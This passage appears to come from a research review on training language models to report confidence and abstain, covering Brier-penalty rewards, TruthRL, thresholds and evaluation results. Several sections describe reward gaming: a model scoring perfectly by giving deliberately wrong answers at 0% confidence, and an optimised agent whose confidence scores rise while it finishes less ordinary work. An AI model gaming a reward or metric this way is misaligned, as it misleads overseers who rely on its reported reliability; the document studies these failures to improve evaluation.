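Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

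$$R = \text{correct}-(q-\text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The best q is therefore p, and with an honest q the reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, because that penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer would then score lower than a deliberately wrong one whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

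Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training and confidence signal | HotpotQA: AUROC2 | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC2 | Other sets: ECE |
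|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and Brier, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term to the reward barely changed accuracy, and it clearly made stated confidence more sensitive and better calibrated. On HotpotQA, however, token probabilities from the model trained only for correctness separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the Brier-trained model's stated confidence did. Training there may therefore have taught the model to express information it already had. That is a harder explanation to support on the other question sets, where stated confidence after training did better than token probability.

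A later method does not aim for calibration. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the reward, and finds a better trade-off between risk and coverage than with Damani and colleagues' reward. Higher accuracy could explain part of this improvement. Optimising the whole curve may also still leave coverage very low for a user who can tolerate few errors.

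### Rewards for abstaining

TruthRL, a method for training abstention, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. If a model's answers lose points on average, this kind of reward pushes it to abstain more often. Once it almost always abstains, nearly all its sampled responses earn 0 points, leaving almost no differences in reward to train on. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically how a model can get stuck there. It proposes making the model always report a confidence, rewarding that confidence with a proper scoring rule, and applying an abstention threshold only when the model is in use.

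Terven and colleagues describe the opposite problem. Their training compares each response with others to the same question. Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of them right. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. Every reward drops by 0.20, so the differences between responses stay the same and the model learns nothing about the higher threshold. The model can learn from the threshold only if it abstains in some of the eight responses.

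### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether training a model to abstain beats putting a threshold on its confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods with thresholds at matched coverage. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. Besides TruthRL, they tested R-Tuning, which trains on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The thresholds used a probe that reads the model's activations. These are the average error rates among answered questions:

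| Method | Trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on a model trained only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL did better than that threshold, but a threshold on the accuracy-trained model roughly matched TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, the threshold did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage was 1.5 percentage points, which came entirely from Qwen3-8B.

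Those three versions gave −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for abstaining. A model that responded perfectly to these incentives would answer when it was at least 25%, 50% or 75% sure, respectively, so its coverage should change a lot between versions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, actual coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points.

Terven and colleagues scored Qwen3-14B by utility at stated thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which had appeared in training. On TriviaQA, the best of four versions trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.009 per question. The original model's calibrated self-check scored 0.024, and a selector trained to judge the answers scored 0.042. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the best version's coverage by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points for a version trained with a penalty that ignored the stated threshold, so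 there is no sign that varying the penalty taught the model to follow the threshold.

### Better sensitivity or a different threshold?

A model can lower its ECE just by becoming more cautious, but that won't raise its AUROC2. Evaluators can use the matched-coverage breakdown described earlier for models that abstain on their own, and d′ on paired tasks for agents.

By these measures, some training improves sensitivity. Terven and colleagues' selector raised AUROC2 from 0.78 to 0.85 on the same answers. When they used the selector's 8,000 marked training examples only to rescale the original self-check, utility stayed at 0.024, so the gain came from a better ranking. As an earlier section explained, TruthRL's advantage over a good threshold on the original model came from better answers, not from better choices about which to withhold.

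### What transfers to new questions

Ranking seems to transfer better than calibration. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on TriviaQA and applied it to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Its AUROC2 was still much better than the original self-check's (0.79 against 0.65). But 46% of the released answers were wrong at a threshold of 65%, which permits an error rate of 35%, and 34% were wrong at a threshold of 85%, which permits 15%. Recalibrating on some marked answers from the new set might fix this, as it did for the correctness predictors in the previous section.

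Damani and colleagues' model kept nearly all its AUROC2 on new subjects, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. When they trained on maths instead, AUROC2 fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects. A separate classifier did better on maths but fell further, from 0.78 to 0.55. Yang and colleagues also report that models trained to choose between solving and delegating kept some of this skill on new subjects and datasets.

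### When the measure becomes the target

Even AUROC2 can improve because a model gives worse answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has an even chance on the other 40. If it answers honestly and states 100% and 50% confidence, it gets about 80 right, with an AUROC2 of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.10. If it deliberately answers the 40 wrongly and states 0% confidence on them, both scores become perfect while its accuracy falls to 60%. Any measure of confidence should therefore be reported with accuracy, especially after training.

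Training can also change the ability a model is supposed to judge. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels recording which problems the models could originally solve, the models kept on average only 34% of their problem-solving performance in maths and 20% in science. In one closely tracked case, the model's decisions increasingly matched the old labels as its real ability declined. To avoid relying on outdated labels, Yang and colleagues retested what each model could solve after training. Reinforcement learning preserved the models' ability almost completely.

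In one condition of Chen and colleagues' study, the software around the agent wrote the file that declares a task impossible. A simple check credited the agent with stopping on 53 of 64 blocked tasks, even though the agent had written none of the files.

A program then searched for better instructions and control software for GPT-5.5, without changing the model. When the search rewarded only correct abstention, the score on the tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94% for command-line tasks and from 42% to 61% for shop tasks. But on 32 blocked shop tasks held out of the search, the score stayed at 25%, and the agent completed only 9 of 32 sound tasks, down from 19. When the search also rewarded completing sound tasks, the agent avoided this loss, but its score on the held-out blocked tasks rose only to 31%, a gain of two tasks.

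In a separate test, the same agent estimated the probability that each unseen shop task was possible. Its AUROC2 on this test rose from 0.63 to 0.86 after the abstention-only search. Someone who looked only at stated confidence would have seen a large improvement, even though the agent was no better at stopping and much worse at finishing ordinary work. Each task was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

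Evaluators should therefore also test a model trained to state confidence on decisions to abstain or delegate, using penalties and subjects that were absent from training. New examples in a familiar format are a weaker check. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, which prevents agents from memorising the answers, but the tasks still come from the same eight categories. An agent could learn to look for those eight kinds of problem and miss others, so evaluators need to keep some kinds out of both training and the tests used to choose between versions of the agent.
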